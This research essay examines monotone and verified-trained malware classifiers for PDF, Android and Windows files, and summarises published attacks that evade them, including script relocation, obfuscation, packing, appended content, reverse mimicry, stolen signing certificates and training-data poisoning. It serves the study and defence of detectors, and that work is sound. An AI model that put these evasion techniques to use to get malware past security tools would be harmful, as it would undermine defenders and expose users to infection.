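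References can form loops, since each page refers back to the list of pages that contains it. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), Šrndić and Laskov therefore kept only the shortest route from the root to each object, which turns the file into a tree. The names along a route form a structural path, such as /OpenAction/JS for a script that runs on opening. Their detector, now known as Hidost, has a yes-or-no feature for each path that occurred in at least 1,000 of their files, which left 6,087 of more than 9 million paths.

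Paths to scripts were typical of malicious files, while paths to metadata, the page count and the page layout were typical of harmless ones. Šrndić and Laskov suggest that malware authors leave out metadata to keep their files small.

Path features suit a monotone model better than PDFrate's 202 counts and sizes, some of which an attacker can lower by inserting content. Adding content to a file normally leaves its existing paths in place, so insertion only changes path features from 0 to 1. Šrndić and Laskov also tried dividing each path's count by the total number of paths in the file, which would have broken the guarantee as EMBER's proportions do. They chose yes-or-no features because these detected malware slightly better.

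Under the shortest-path rule, if an attacker adds a shorter route to an object already in the file, the extractor should record the new path and drop the old one, so an addition would lower a feature's value. This may rarely matter in practice, but it means the certificates below strictly apply to sets of paths, not to every file an attacker could build.

Šrndić and Laskov tested their unconstrained classifiers against an attacker who can only add features. Adding a single feature got a real malicious file past their decision tree. To attack two support vector machines, they copied all the paths from the harmless file that the model was most certain about into 5,000 malicious vectors. The linear machine then detected only about half of them. The nonlinear machine missed 30, up from 28 before the attack, but the researchers had no mathematical explanation for its resistance. An automated search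 by other researchers later evaded Hidost anyway, which illustrates that a failed attack is weak evidence of an unconstrained model's security.

### Two kinds of certificate

Chen and colleagues used the Contagio collection of PDF files. They trained on 6,896 malicious and 6,296 harmless files and tested on 3,448 malicious and 2,698 harmless ones. Hidost's extractor found 3,514 different paths in the training files. These paths belong to 42 subtrees, one for each entry the root can have.

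The researchers measured an attack by the number of these subtrees it changes. An attacker limited to one subtree still has a great deal of freedom. The one under "Pages" contains 1,195 path features, so there are 2^1,195 ways to fill it. They considered the following changes to a malicious file:

- inserting anything into one subtree, into 41 subtrees or into all 42
- deleting any part of one subtree, or of two

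Verified robust accuracy is the share of malicious test files that a detector provably still flags after any change of the stated kind. When that change is insertion into all 42 subtrees, the guarantee is the same one that a monotone classifier gives against additions.

The monotone models were XGBoost ensembles of 10 to 2,000 trees with monotone constraints. The other models were neural networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. Some of the networks used verified training, which works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit adds 0.9 if a file runs a script on opening, −0.3 if it has metadata and −0.2 if it specifies a page layout (the weights are invented). For a malicious file with only the script, the unit's value is 0.9. If an attacker may insert the other two features, the value can fall to 0.4, so verified training uses the range from 0.4 to 0.9.

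The verifier carries such ranges through every layer until it has a range for the final score. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, the file is certified. Training reduces the sum of the ordinary error and the worst-case error that the ranges allow.

Verified training can cover deletion, which a monotone constraint cannot. But each certificate covers only one file, as with randomised smoothing, so the next malicious file may not have one. A missing certificate also does not prove that an attack exists, because the calculated score ranges may combine extremes that never occur together and so be wider than an attacker can produce.

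### Opposite weaknesses

The table gives the false positive rate on unmodified files, followed by the verified robust accuracy for each kind of change.

| Model | False positives | Insertion, one subtree | Insertion, anywhere | Deletion, one subtree | Deletion, two subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.25% | 49.82% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 99.04% | 99.04% | 7.67% | 0% |
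| Network verified for changes to one subtree | 0.56% | 91.86% | 0% | 99.68% | 85.28% |
| Network verified for the same changes and insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.00% | 88.99% | 99.03% | 58.58% |

If the monotone model detects a malicious file, it will still detect it after any insertion. The 99.04% figure is slightly lower than the guaranteed detection rate, because Chen and colleagues used the model's accuracy on all test files, including harmless ones. The model's false positive rate corresponds to 48 false alarms, which leaves about 11 missed malicious files and a guaranteed detection rate of about 99.7%.

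The same model is certified against deletion within one subtree for only 7.67% of malicious files, and for none if the attacker may delete from two. The researchers obtained the 7.67% figure by deleting each whole subtree in turn. If the model still flags a file every time, it must also flag the file after any partial deletion within one subtree, since that leaves more features in place.

They call the result a lower bound. It seems to be exact for deletions as they define them, because deleting a whole subtree is one of the permitted changes. It is a lower bound on resistance to real malware, since many of these deletions remove the malicious script and leave a harmless file, which a detector does not need to flag.

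By contrast, the ordinary network provably withstands any deletion from one subtree for 90.25% of the files, but has no such guarantee against insertion. This is probably because it treats missing benign evidence as suspicious, and a deletion cannot supply that evidence. A monotone model has to rely on the suspicious features that are present, so if most of them are in one subtree, deleting it leaves too little evidence to flag the file.

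Verified training for one-subtree changes gives certificates against both insertion and deletion, with 15 false alarms among the 2,698 harmless files, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. But the insertion certificate covers only one subtree, and the network has no certificates against an attacker who can insert into all of them. A gradient-based attack that could insert anywhere evaded the network with every file.

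Also training the network against insertion anywhere raises its false alarms to 51, about the same as for the monotone trees. The resulting network has far more certificates against deletion than the trees but fewer against unlimited insertion. It took 84 minutes to train, compared with about one minute for the 100 trees.

Chen and colleagues also retrained a network, without verification, on files with inserted and deleted subtrees. A gradient attack limited to inserting into one subtree failed for 84.6% of malicious files, but the verifier could not certify any of them. When the attack could insert anywhere, it failed for 94.7%. The second attack could make every insertion available to the first, so its higher failure rate partly reflects a poor search. The network's true resistance to insertion is at most 84.6%.

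### Attacks on vectors and on working files

The certificates do not cover an attacker who mixes unlimited insertions and deletions. Chen and colleagues tried several such attacks, some on feature vectors and some on real files.

An exact solver, which finds the smallest set of feature changes that turns a detection into a miss, evaded every monotone tree model on every malicious file. Evading the 10-tree model took at most 6 changes, and no model took more than 15. Using more than 100 trees didn't help. Since adding features can't lower a monotone model's score, every successful attack must have included a deletion.

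The researchers then turned 495 of the altered vectors back into PDF files. The 100-tree model missed all of them, but none still worked as malware, because the solver had deleted the malicious script. The attack shows how few features support each detection, but not that any malware can get past the model.

Chen and colleagues compare this with a gradient attack on the network verified for changes to one subtree. That network still detected 10.54% of the vectors after 15 changes, and they conclude that it is more robust than the monotone trees. The comparison favours the network, because the solver always finds the smallest successful change and a gradient attack may miss it. The gradient attack also usually broke the files. On average, the networks in the study detected less than 1% of the vectors it produced, but about 94% of the attempts failed when the altered file also had to work as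 malware.

An evolutionary attack avoids this problem by editing real files at random, keeping the most promising versions and opening them in a sandbox to check that they still behave maliciously. A single edit got 99.6% of malicious files past the ordinary network. The attack eventually got every file past the network verified for changes to one subtree, but some needed up to 43 edits. It made little progress against the monotone trees. Its search correctly favoured deletions, but these sometimes removed the malicious script.

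The researchers therefore designed attacks for the strongest models. Against the 100 monotone trees, they moved the malicious script to another part of the file where a PDF reader would still run it. One such move reduced detection to 29.7%, and further deletions reduced it to zero. No file required more than 10 feature changes. The malware still works after the move, but the monotone guarantee does not apply because moving a script removes one path as well as adding another. This is much stronger evidence against the monotone model than the solver's result.

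According to Chen and colleagues, moving the script does not work against the network verified for changes to one subtree, because its training covers both insertion and deletion. This resistance has been shown only experimentally. The network's certificates cover insertion and deletion separately, but neither covers moving a script, which combines the two.

An attack that spread its changes over many subtrees evaded this network with a median of only 8 edits per file, down from 11 for the earlier evolutionary attack. These edits changed a median of 289 features, compared with the 10 changes that defeated the monotone trees, but feature counts exaggerate the difficulty because one inserted subtree can add hundreds of paths. The network that was also verified for insertion anywhere still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of a combined attack. The search had stalled by then, so a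 better one might have reduced this further.

### A malicious payload in a harmless document

An attacker can also start from a harmless PDF and insert the malicious part of another file, an attack called reverse mimicry. Chen and colleagues did this with payloads from their malicious test files and kept the 250 resulting PDFs that still worked as malware.

The 100 monotone trees detected 48.8% of them. The network verified for insertion anywhere detected 50.8%, only five more files. The ordinary network and the one verified only for changes to one subtree detected none.

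This is consistent with the monotonicity theorem, which protects files the classifier already detects. The attack starts from a harmless file with a low score. Inserting the payload can raise that score but cannot lower it, and for about half of the files it stayed below the threshold.

The attack also both adds and removes features relative to the original malware. The researchers transferred only the objects that an analysis tool had marked as suspicious, so other paths stayed behind. If the new file had contained every path of a detected malicious file, the monotone model would have had to flag it, however much harmless content surrounded it.

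The attack also shows that the missed files' original scores depended partly on features the payload did not need. If the paths needed to run the payload had been enough for a detection, moving the payload to another document would not have helped them evade detection.

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a detector that handles this attack much better. It represents a PDF as a graph of objects and uses a language model to describe each object. The best version detected every file in the paper's reverse mimicry test. Its language model had learned from Contagio and newer PDFs, including the files later used to measure accuracy, though without their labels. When the language model had learned from Contagio alone, the detector caught only 42%. The detector has no certificate, and a white-box attack on its graph evaded the best version in 2% of cases.

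### What an old, easy dataset can support

Contagio is an easy test. Its malicious files average about 26 tree nodes and its harmless files about 206, according to *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* (2023), so tree size alone separates them fairly well. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) found that almost all PDF detectors were very accurate on ordinary malware, whichever kind of features they used. Contagio's files are also old. Chen and colleagues checked for malicious behaviour with Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP.

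Accuracy in such tests is a poor guide to accuracy in daily use. Hidost's support vector machine detected 99.9% of malware in the laboratory, but only 87.1% over ten weeks of newly arriving files, even though Šrndić and Laskov retrained it every week. In one week it missed 1,842 files that all had the same paths, so a single wrong decision reduced that week's detections by 37%. When researchers split such a collection at random, near-copies of many test files end up in the training data.

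Liu and colleagues tested how well one of the certified models works on PDFs newer than Contagio. They ran the released version of the network verified for changes to one subtree and insertion anywhere, using about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 harmless files.

| | Contagio | Newer files |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.15% | 85.15% |
| Detection rate | 99.97% | 97.04% |
| False positive rate | 1.89% | 25.28% |

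The network still detected most malware, but it flagged a quarter of harmless files, which makes it useless as a filter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to harmless PDFs having changed faster than malicious ones. Their own detector, with both of its parts trained only on Contagio, had a false positive rate of 8.6% on the same files, so old training data alone causes many false positives. They did not run an ordinary network on Hidost's features, so it's unclear how much verified training contributed to the network's higher rate.

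They did not test the monotone trees either. Like the verified network, the trees have to ignore benign evidence, and they had almost the same false positive rate on Contagio. If newer harmless documents more often contain scripts and forms, the trees would probably raise many more false alarms too. Retraining on recent files would help only to the extent that the suspicious paths are still rare in harmless documents.

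The newer files also exposed problems with extraction. Poppler, Hidost's PDF parser, failed on 632 of the roughly 65,000 files in the two collections combined. If the parser cannot read a file, the classifier receives no feature vector and the certificate does not apply. The PDF format also allows several spellings of the same name, which can hide a path from the extractor while a PDF reader still processes it correctly.

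More recent benchmarks do not seem much harder without an attack. *CIC-Trap4Phish* (2026) reports that one detector's accuracy was 99.89% on Contagio and 98.69% on a 2022 collection of evasive PDF malware. *RIT PDFMal 2026* introduces a dataset of 24,337 files, on which boosted trees reached an F1 score above 99%. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) says the malicious files date from 2017 to 2025. The dataset describes each file by 42 numbers, such as its size, page count and title length. Those features resemble PDFrate's more than Hidost's, so a designer would have to check which of them an insertion can lower before training a monotone model.

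The contrast between insertion and deletion should hold on other datasets, because it follows from the monotonicity constraint, which doesn't help a model withstand deletions. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The 7.67% depends on how many separate signs of malice a typical Contagio file contains, and malware with more of them could still reach the threshold after losing a subtree. The false positive rate of 1.78% is probably close to the best case, given how much more malware Incer and colleagues' monotone classifier missed on Windows.

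## How attackers get outside the addition-only assumption

Moving a script inside a PDF defeated the monotone trees because the move removed one feature while adding another. Attackers can also lower the feature values of Android apps and Windows programs by rewriting the malware or hiding its contents from the feature extractor. A monotone classifier may then give the file a lower score without violating the theorem.

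### Hiding features in Android apps

*DroidBreaker* measures how well an automatic tool can disguise Android malware. The tool adds components such as permissions and web addresses, but it also obfuscates existing ones, hiding them without changing what the app does. It can rename the app's modules, encrypt web addresses in the code, and disguise function calls so that a static extractor no longer detects them. The corresponding features change from 1 to 0.

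To plan a white-box attack, the tool uses a matrix E with a row for each feature and a column for each available change. An entry is +1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature, and 0 otherwise. For a linear detector with weights w₁ to wₙ, change j alters the score by

w₁E₁ⱼ + w₂E₂ⱼ + … + wₙEₙⱼ

If no weight is negative, only changes with a −1 in their column can lower the score.

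In the invented Android example from the first section, a monotone detector with a threshold of 2.0 gave the app a score of 3.2. If the attacker hides the function call that reads the phone's identification number, which has a weight of 1.4, the score falls to 1.8 and the detector no longer flags the app.

In the white-box test, *DroidBreaker* attacked a linear detector and a version of it designed to resist attacks. It evaded both with all 100 malicious apps, changing an average of 1.0 features per app against the first and 6.2 against the second. In a black-box test on apps from 2018, it evaded four detectors with 94% to 100% of the apps after at most ten queries. On apps from 2020 to 2022, it evaded three detectors with 85% to 96% of the apps after at most 40 queries. The share of VirusTotal's engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13% after the attack, but only to 22% when the apps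 were signed again without changing their code.

The figures show that automatic hiding is practical. They don't measure how often it would defeat a monotone detector, because none of the four research detectors was monotone and the figures combine the effects of adding and hiding.

The tool can hide module names, function calls and addresses, but it can only add permissions and hardware features. A designer can therefore calculate a monotone detector's worst case against the tool by setting every feature the tool can hide to 0, leaving the others unchanged, and computing the score. If the detector still flags this vector, no mixture of hiding and adding can get the app past it, because additions cannot lower the score. This certificate is valid only until someone builds a tool that can hide more features. With an unconstrained neural network, the designer would also have to search through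 the possible additions.

Hiding a feature can also leave a trace. The *DroidBreaker* paper gives an example in which hiding one feature adds another with the same weight, so the score doesn't change. A monotone detector can use such traces as evidence, as Incer and colleagues did with packing, but this works only if harmless apps rarely have them.

In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) attack detectors of Windows malware by modifying a program's existing bytes, which can destroy the byte sequences that a classifier looks for. They recommend adding detection methods that do not use machine learning, because defences for the classifiers may still be vulnerable.

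*Mal2GCN* (2021) proposes a non-negative network that stays monotone when an attacker inserts harmless-looking code into the malware's functions. According to the paper, an attacker would instead have to change the pattern of the malware's malicious behaviour, which would take much more effort. But obfuscation can change the features a static detector extracts without changing what the malware does. In *DroidBreaker*'s test of 50 modified apps on a real phone, 46 still made the same monitored function calls as the originals.

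### Content that the detector cannot see

Packing compresses or encrypts a program, which hides many of its features at once. MRG Effitas, an antivirus-testing company, reports in *Machine learning evasion contest* that packers are still the most common way past static signatures. Most machine-learning detectors do not unpack files, so they either treat packing itself as suspicious or let the file through.

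Incer and colleagues treated packing as a feature that attackers can add but would not want to remove, since unpacked malware is easier to recognise. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) found that unpacking malware helped it evade one classifier. When they unpacked malware that had been packed with UPX, a popular free packer, the detection rate of boosted trees trained on EMBER features fell from 89% to 66%. When they packed malware that had not been packed, the rate rose from 67% to 88%. An attacker may therefore gain by no longer packing if the detector relies this heavily on the packer flag, and monotonicity does not prevent the score from falling when a feature is removed.

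Attackers can also embed malware in another program. The file then contains the original malware, but an extractor that reads only the outer program's import table misses the malware's imports. Ceschin and colleagues recommend that extractors examine embedded programs too. If an import feature were 1 whenever either the outer program or an embedded one had that import, embedding the malware would not lower any import feature. The extractor would still miss the malware's imports if the embedded program were encrypted.

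Attackers can also leave the malicious part out of the file and have the program download it later. A static extractor cannot find features in content that is not yet in the file. Ceschin and colleagues prepared such versions of 50 malicious programs for an evasion contest, but did not submit them because the contest's sandbox had no internet connection.

Dynamic analysis can recover much of what packing and delayed downloads hide, because malware has to unpack or fetch its code before using it. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using non-negative models on features from dynamic analysis for this reason, but point out that the guarantee would then depend on whether malware can detect the virtual machine it runs in. *DroidBreaker* used a physical phone partly because many malicious apps recognise and evade emulators.

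Adding code to a program can remove features from a sandbox's report. If the added code detects the sandbox and stops the malware from doing anything harmful there, the log contains no malicious events. The log still only grows during each run, as Chistyakov and colleagues require, but the modified program's log may lack events that appear in the original's.

Monitoring of programs on users' computers is harder to avoid, because malware has to act there to achieve anything. The detector then works while the malware is already running, as in Kaspersky's ransomware example. Attackers can also change what the malware does. *Tarallo* modified malware, ran it again in a sandbox, and found that it could still evade two behaviour-based detectors. Both were recurrent neural networks without a monotone constraint, so the result does not show how a monotone detector would have performed.

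*Tarallo* runs the same malware several times and records all its behaviours. If a program behaves differently from one run to the next, some of its features may change from 1 to 0 even though nobody has modified it. A designer could reduce this problem by running each file several times and setting a feature to 1 if it appears in any run. This takes more computing time and gives harmless programs more chances to appear suspicious.

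### Additions that hide existing evidence

If an extractor has a size limit, adding content to a file can make it miss content that was already there. For example, if it reads only the first 2 megabytes, anything inserted near the beginning may push malicious code past the limit. A later version of MalConv avoids this problem by removing the length limit.

MalConv's padding causes a similar problem, as described earlier. *Mal2GCN* reports that several other studies also evaded the non-negative version by appending content, and attributes this to the layer that converts bytes into vectors. The two explanations are compatible, because the conversion does not order bytes by how suspicious they are, so replacing a padding symbol with a byte can lower the network's inputs.

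Shortcuts in a scanner can have the same effect. MRG Effitas found that fewer antivirus engines detected some malicious files after contestants added sections to them. The company suspects that some engines save time by checking simple properties, such as the number of sections, before they look for signatures. If so, the added sections caused those engines to skip a test that the original files would have failed.

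Extraction can also fail completely, leaving a file with no feature vector. If the operator lets such files through, attackers can get any detected file past the classifier by making it unreadable to the extractor. The addition-only guarantee holds only if the detector flags every such file or sends it to another detector that is at least as strict.

This policy can add false positives. Poppler failed on about 1% of the files in the PDF collections described in the previous section. If it failed equally often on harmless documents, flagging every failure would alone produce a false positive rate of about 1%.

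### Trusted signatures on malware

The reversed signature features of Incer and colleagues are safe only if attackers cannot get a trusted company's signature on malware.

Microsoft names LockerGoga, ShadowHammer, Kovter and Balamid as malware families that have carried signatures from trusted certificates. In many such cases, the attackers impersonated a registered business and tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate. Embrace The Red, a security blog, describes getting past malware detection models in a 2020 contest by signing the files.

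A certificate obtained this way does not automatically defeat the classifier of Incer and colleagues, which trusted only well-established signers from a hand-checked list. A newly invented business would not qualify, and impersonating an established company would work only if the check could not tell the false certificate from the company's real ones. An attacker who stole an established company's signing key could pass the check, at least until the company or the operator noticed.

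Microsoft's monotone models avoid this risk by ignoring signatures. This makes harmless software harder to recognise, but an attacker gains nothing by obtaining a signing certificate. Whether to trust signatures depends on how many false alarms they prevent and how quickly the operator can remove a compromised signer from the trusted list.

### Poisoned training data and induced false alarms

A monotone classifier's guarantee applies only once the classifier is trained, so it does not cover attackers who influence what the classifier learns. By poisoning the training data, they can make a suspicious feature look ordinary. In the earlier decision-tree example, 80 of 100 programs that recorded keystrokes were malicious, compared with 24 of 120 that did not. Suppose an attacker gets 300 harmless programs that also record keystrokes into the training data. Only 80 of the 400 programs with the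 feature are then malicious. This is 20%, the same as among the other programs, so splitting on the feature no longer helps.

Monotonicity limits the damage somewhat. If the attacker added 1,000 such programs, an unconstrained tree could learn that recording keystrokes is a sign of harmless software. A monotone tree would reject that split, so at worst it would ignore the feature. That may still let a lot of malware through, because the next model may no longer flag files whose detection depended on it.

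In a real training set with hundreds of thousands of files, an attacker would need many programs to neutralise a common feature, but might need only a few for a rare one. The programs are harmless, so they do not need false labels. A defender could limit how many training files come from one source, or compare the new model with the old one on known malware before deploying it, but neither measure gives a guarantee.

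An attacker might also want the detector to flag harmless files. Developers have no reason to get their own software flagged, but malware authors could benefit if the detector blocked popular programs so often that its operator raised the threshold or turned it off.

Monotone models are especially prone to flagging harmless files that an attacker has altered, because nothing in the file can offset the suspicious features the attacker adds. Ordinary detectors are easy to fool this way too. MRG Effitas packed the Windows calculator with UPX, and at least one machine-learning engine on VirusTotal flagged it. Two other packers caused more detections.

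To cause a false alarm for a particular victim, the attacker has to change a harmless file before the detector scans it. Changing a signed program invalidates its signature, so the attack is probably more practical with documents, emails and unsigned programs. A list of approved files would prevent false alarms on unmodified copies but not on altered ones.

### The 2019 evasion contest

In August 2019, the security company Endgame, which later joined Elastic, launched a contest with MRG Effitas and the sandbox company VMRay. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* confirms that one of the three target models was a non-negative MalConv. The others were an ordinary MalConv and boosted trees on EMBER features. Contestants received the models' code and parameters and had to modify 50 malicious Windows programs to get them past all three. A sandbox checked that the modified programs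 behaved as before.

About 70 people registered, and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman, who had introduced the non-negative MalConv with co-authors, won with the maximum of 150 points, one for each pairing of program and model. Ceschin and colleagues also evaded the models in all 150 cases.

Contestants appended data, added sections from harmless programs, or packed the malware. Ceschin and colleagues found that appending random data alone worked in some cases, and had more effect above 1 megabyte. To evade every model, they embedded each malicious program in a new one and added data from Windows system files. In one case, the non-negative network gave the original malware a 75% probability of being malicious but classified the modified version as harmless with 98.7% confidence. That was higher than its 73.3% confidence that the system file supplying the added data was harmless.

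The thresholds should have made evasion harder. Elastic says the organisers set them so that each model detected all 50 original programs, which gave both neural networks a false positive rate above 50%. Ceschin and colleagues found that the non-negative network flagged 88% of the programs and 81% of the libraries in a clean installation of Windows. To evade this network, a modified file therefore needed a lower maliciousness score than most of those Windows files.

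A monotone classifier should not have failed when contestants only added content, unless the additions lowered its inputs. Padding is one possible reason, but the network's output layer provides another. Ceschin and colleagues describe it as a softmax, which computes separate scores for "malicious" and "harmless" and compares them. With scores m and b, the probability that a file is malicious is

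1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵐ)

Even if adding features can never lower the malicious score m or the benign score b, the probability of malice can fall because b may rise by more than m. For example, if m = 3 and b = 1, the probability is 88%. If an addition raises m to 4 and b to 5, the probability drops to 27%, although the evidence of malice has increased.

Fleshman and colleagues warned in 2018 that the non-negative constraint gives no protection when a network is trained with a softmax, citing a proof that such a network has an equivalent unconstrained form. Their own malware network used a single output instead. The documentation for a later version of MalConv, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, calls its non-negative training option faulty for the same reason and tells users to avoid it.

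If the contest's network did use a softmax, it was not monotone, and its failure is weak evidence about correctly built monotone classifiers. The embedding attack would also have violated the premise about extraction, because it changed the header and moved the malware's bytes into different windows. The contest results do not show how many evasions were due to each cause.

Traditional antivirus signature scanning did better against simple additions; MRG Effitas reports that it still detected most files with appended data. A signature that matches a particular piece of code is a monotone rule, since appending content does not remove that code.

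The contest ran again in 2020 and added a part for defenders. Ceschin, Botacin and Lüders report that their team again evaded every model, and that storing malware in encoded form worked against detectors that read raw bytes. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence, which stopped most attacks but failed against some that relied on obfuscation. The defence used only static analysis, so it could not observe what the hidden code did.

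### What removal costs an attacker

Supporters of monotone detectors do not claim that the detectors stop every attack. Incer and colleagues want to raise the attacker's costs, ideally until attacks are no longer profitable. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to remove features is valuable because removing features takes more effort than adding them.

There is only weak evidence that removing features is much harder than adding them. Incer and colleagues judged that removing most of their chosen features was "not trivial", but did not measure how long it takes or how often it breaks the malware. The survey of PDF evasion that Fleshman and colleagues cite covered research papers, not the behaviour of criminals. Elastic says that real attackers more often change the source code or the way they compile it. A monotone detector may not create much extra work for attackers who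 already do this.

*DroidBreaker* reports one of the few direct comparisons of original and modified apps, based on their error logs and function calls when run on a phone. Its table includes AdvDroidZero, which Herzog and colleagues also used in their experiments, and ADE, an older tool that adds and hides features.

| Tool | Changes | Apps that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| *DroidBreaker* | adds and hides | 46 of 50 |
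| AdvDroidZero | adds | 28 of 50 |
| ADE | adds and hides | 8 of 50 |

The tool that only adds features was less reliable than *DroidBreaker*, mainly because it transplants large blocks of code that can conflict with the rest of the app. This doesn't show that hiding features is easier than adding them, since *DroidBreaker* also adds features, and does so with much smaller changes. The comparison with ADE is even less exact, because the researchers had to test ADE on a different set of apps. But the results suggest that a tool's quality can matter more than whether it adds or hides features.

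Automation also spreads the cost. If a tool costs F to develop and v to use on each file, the average cost for n files is

F/n + v

Hiding features without breaking an app may take considerable skill, which makes F large. But the cost per file falls as more attackers use the tool. Microsoft notes that criminals can already buy antivirus evasion services instead of developing their own methods. *DroidBreaker*'s test against VirusTotal took about a minute per app, depending mainly on VirusTotal's processing time.

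*DroidBreaker* uses fixed transformations and a search algorithm, not a language model. A language model that can rewrite source code might also replace one way of achieving a malicious goal with another, which would make the changes that Incer and colleagues considered difficult easier. How much easier would depend on how often the rewritten malware still worked, a measure on which ADE did badly.

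Incer and colleagues suggest that regular retraining can help keep removal difficult. Attackers first remove features that their malware does not need, and the next model learns from those that remain, which should become harder to remove over time. This seems plausible, but the model may also have less evidence for distinguishing malware from harmless files.

The extra effort is probably greatest for someone who has bought finished malware and has no source code or obfuscation tool. It is less for a developer, and less still for a customer of an evasion service that has already automated the work. A monotone detector can still keep evasion harder for all of them if it relies on features that the malware needs and that no available tool can hide.
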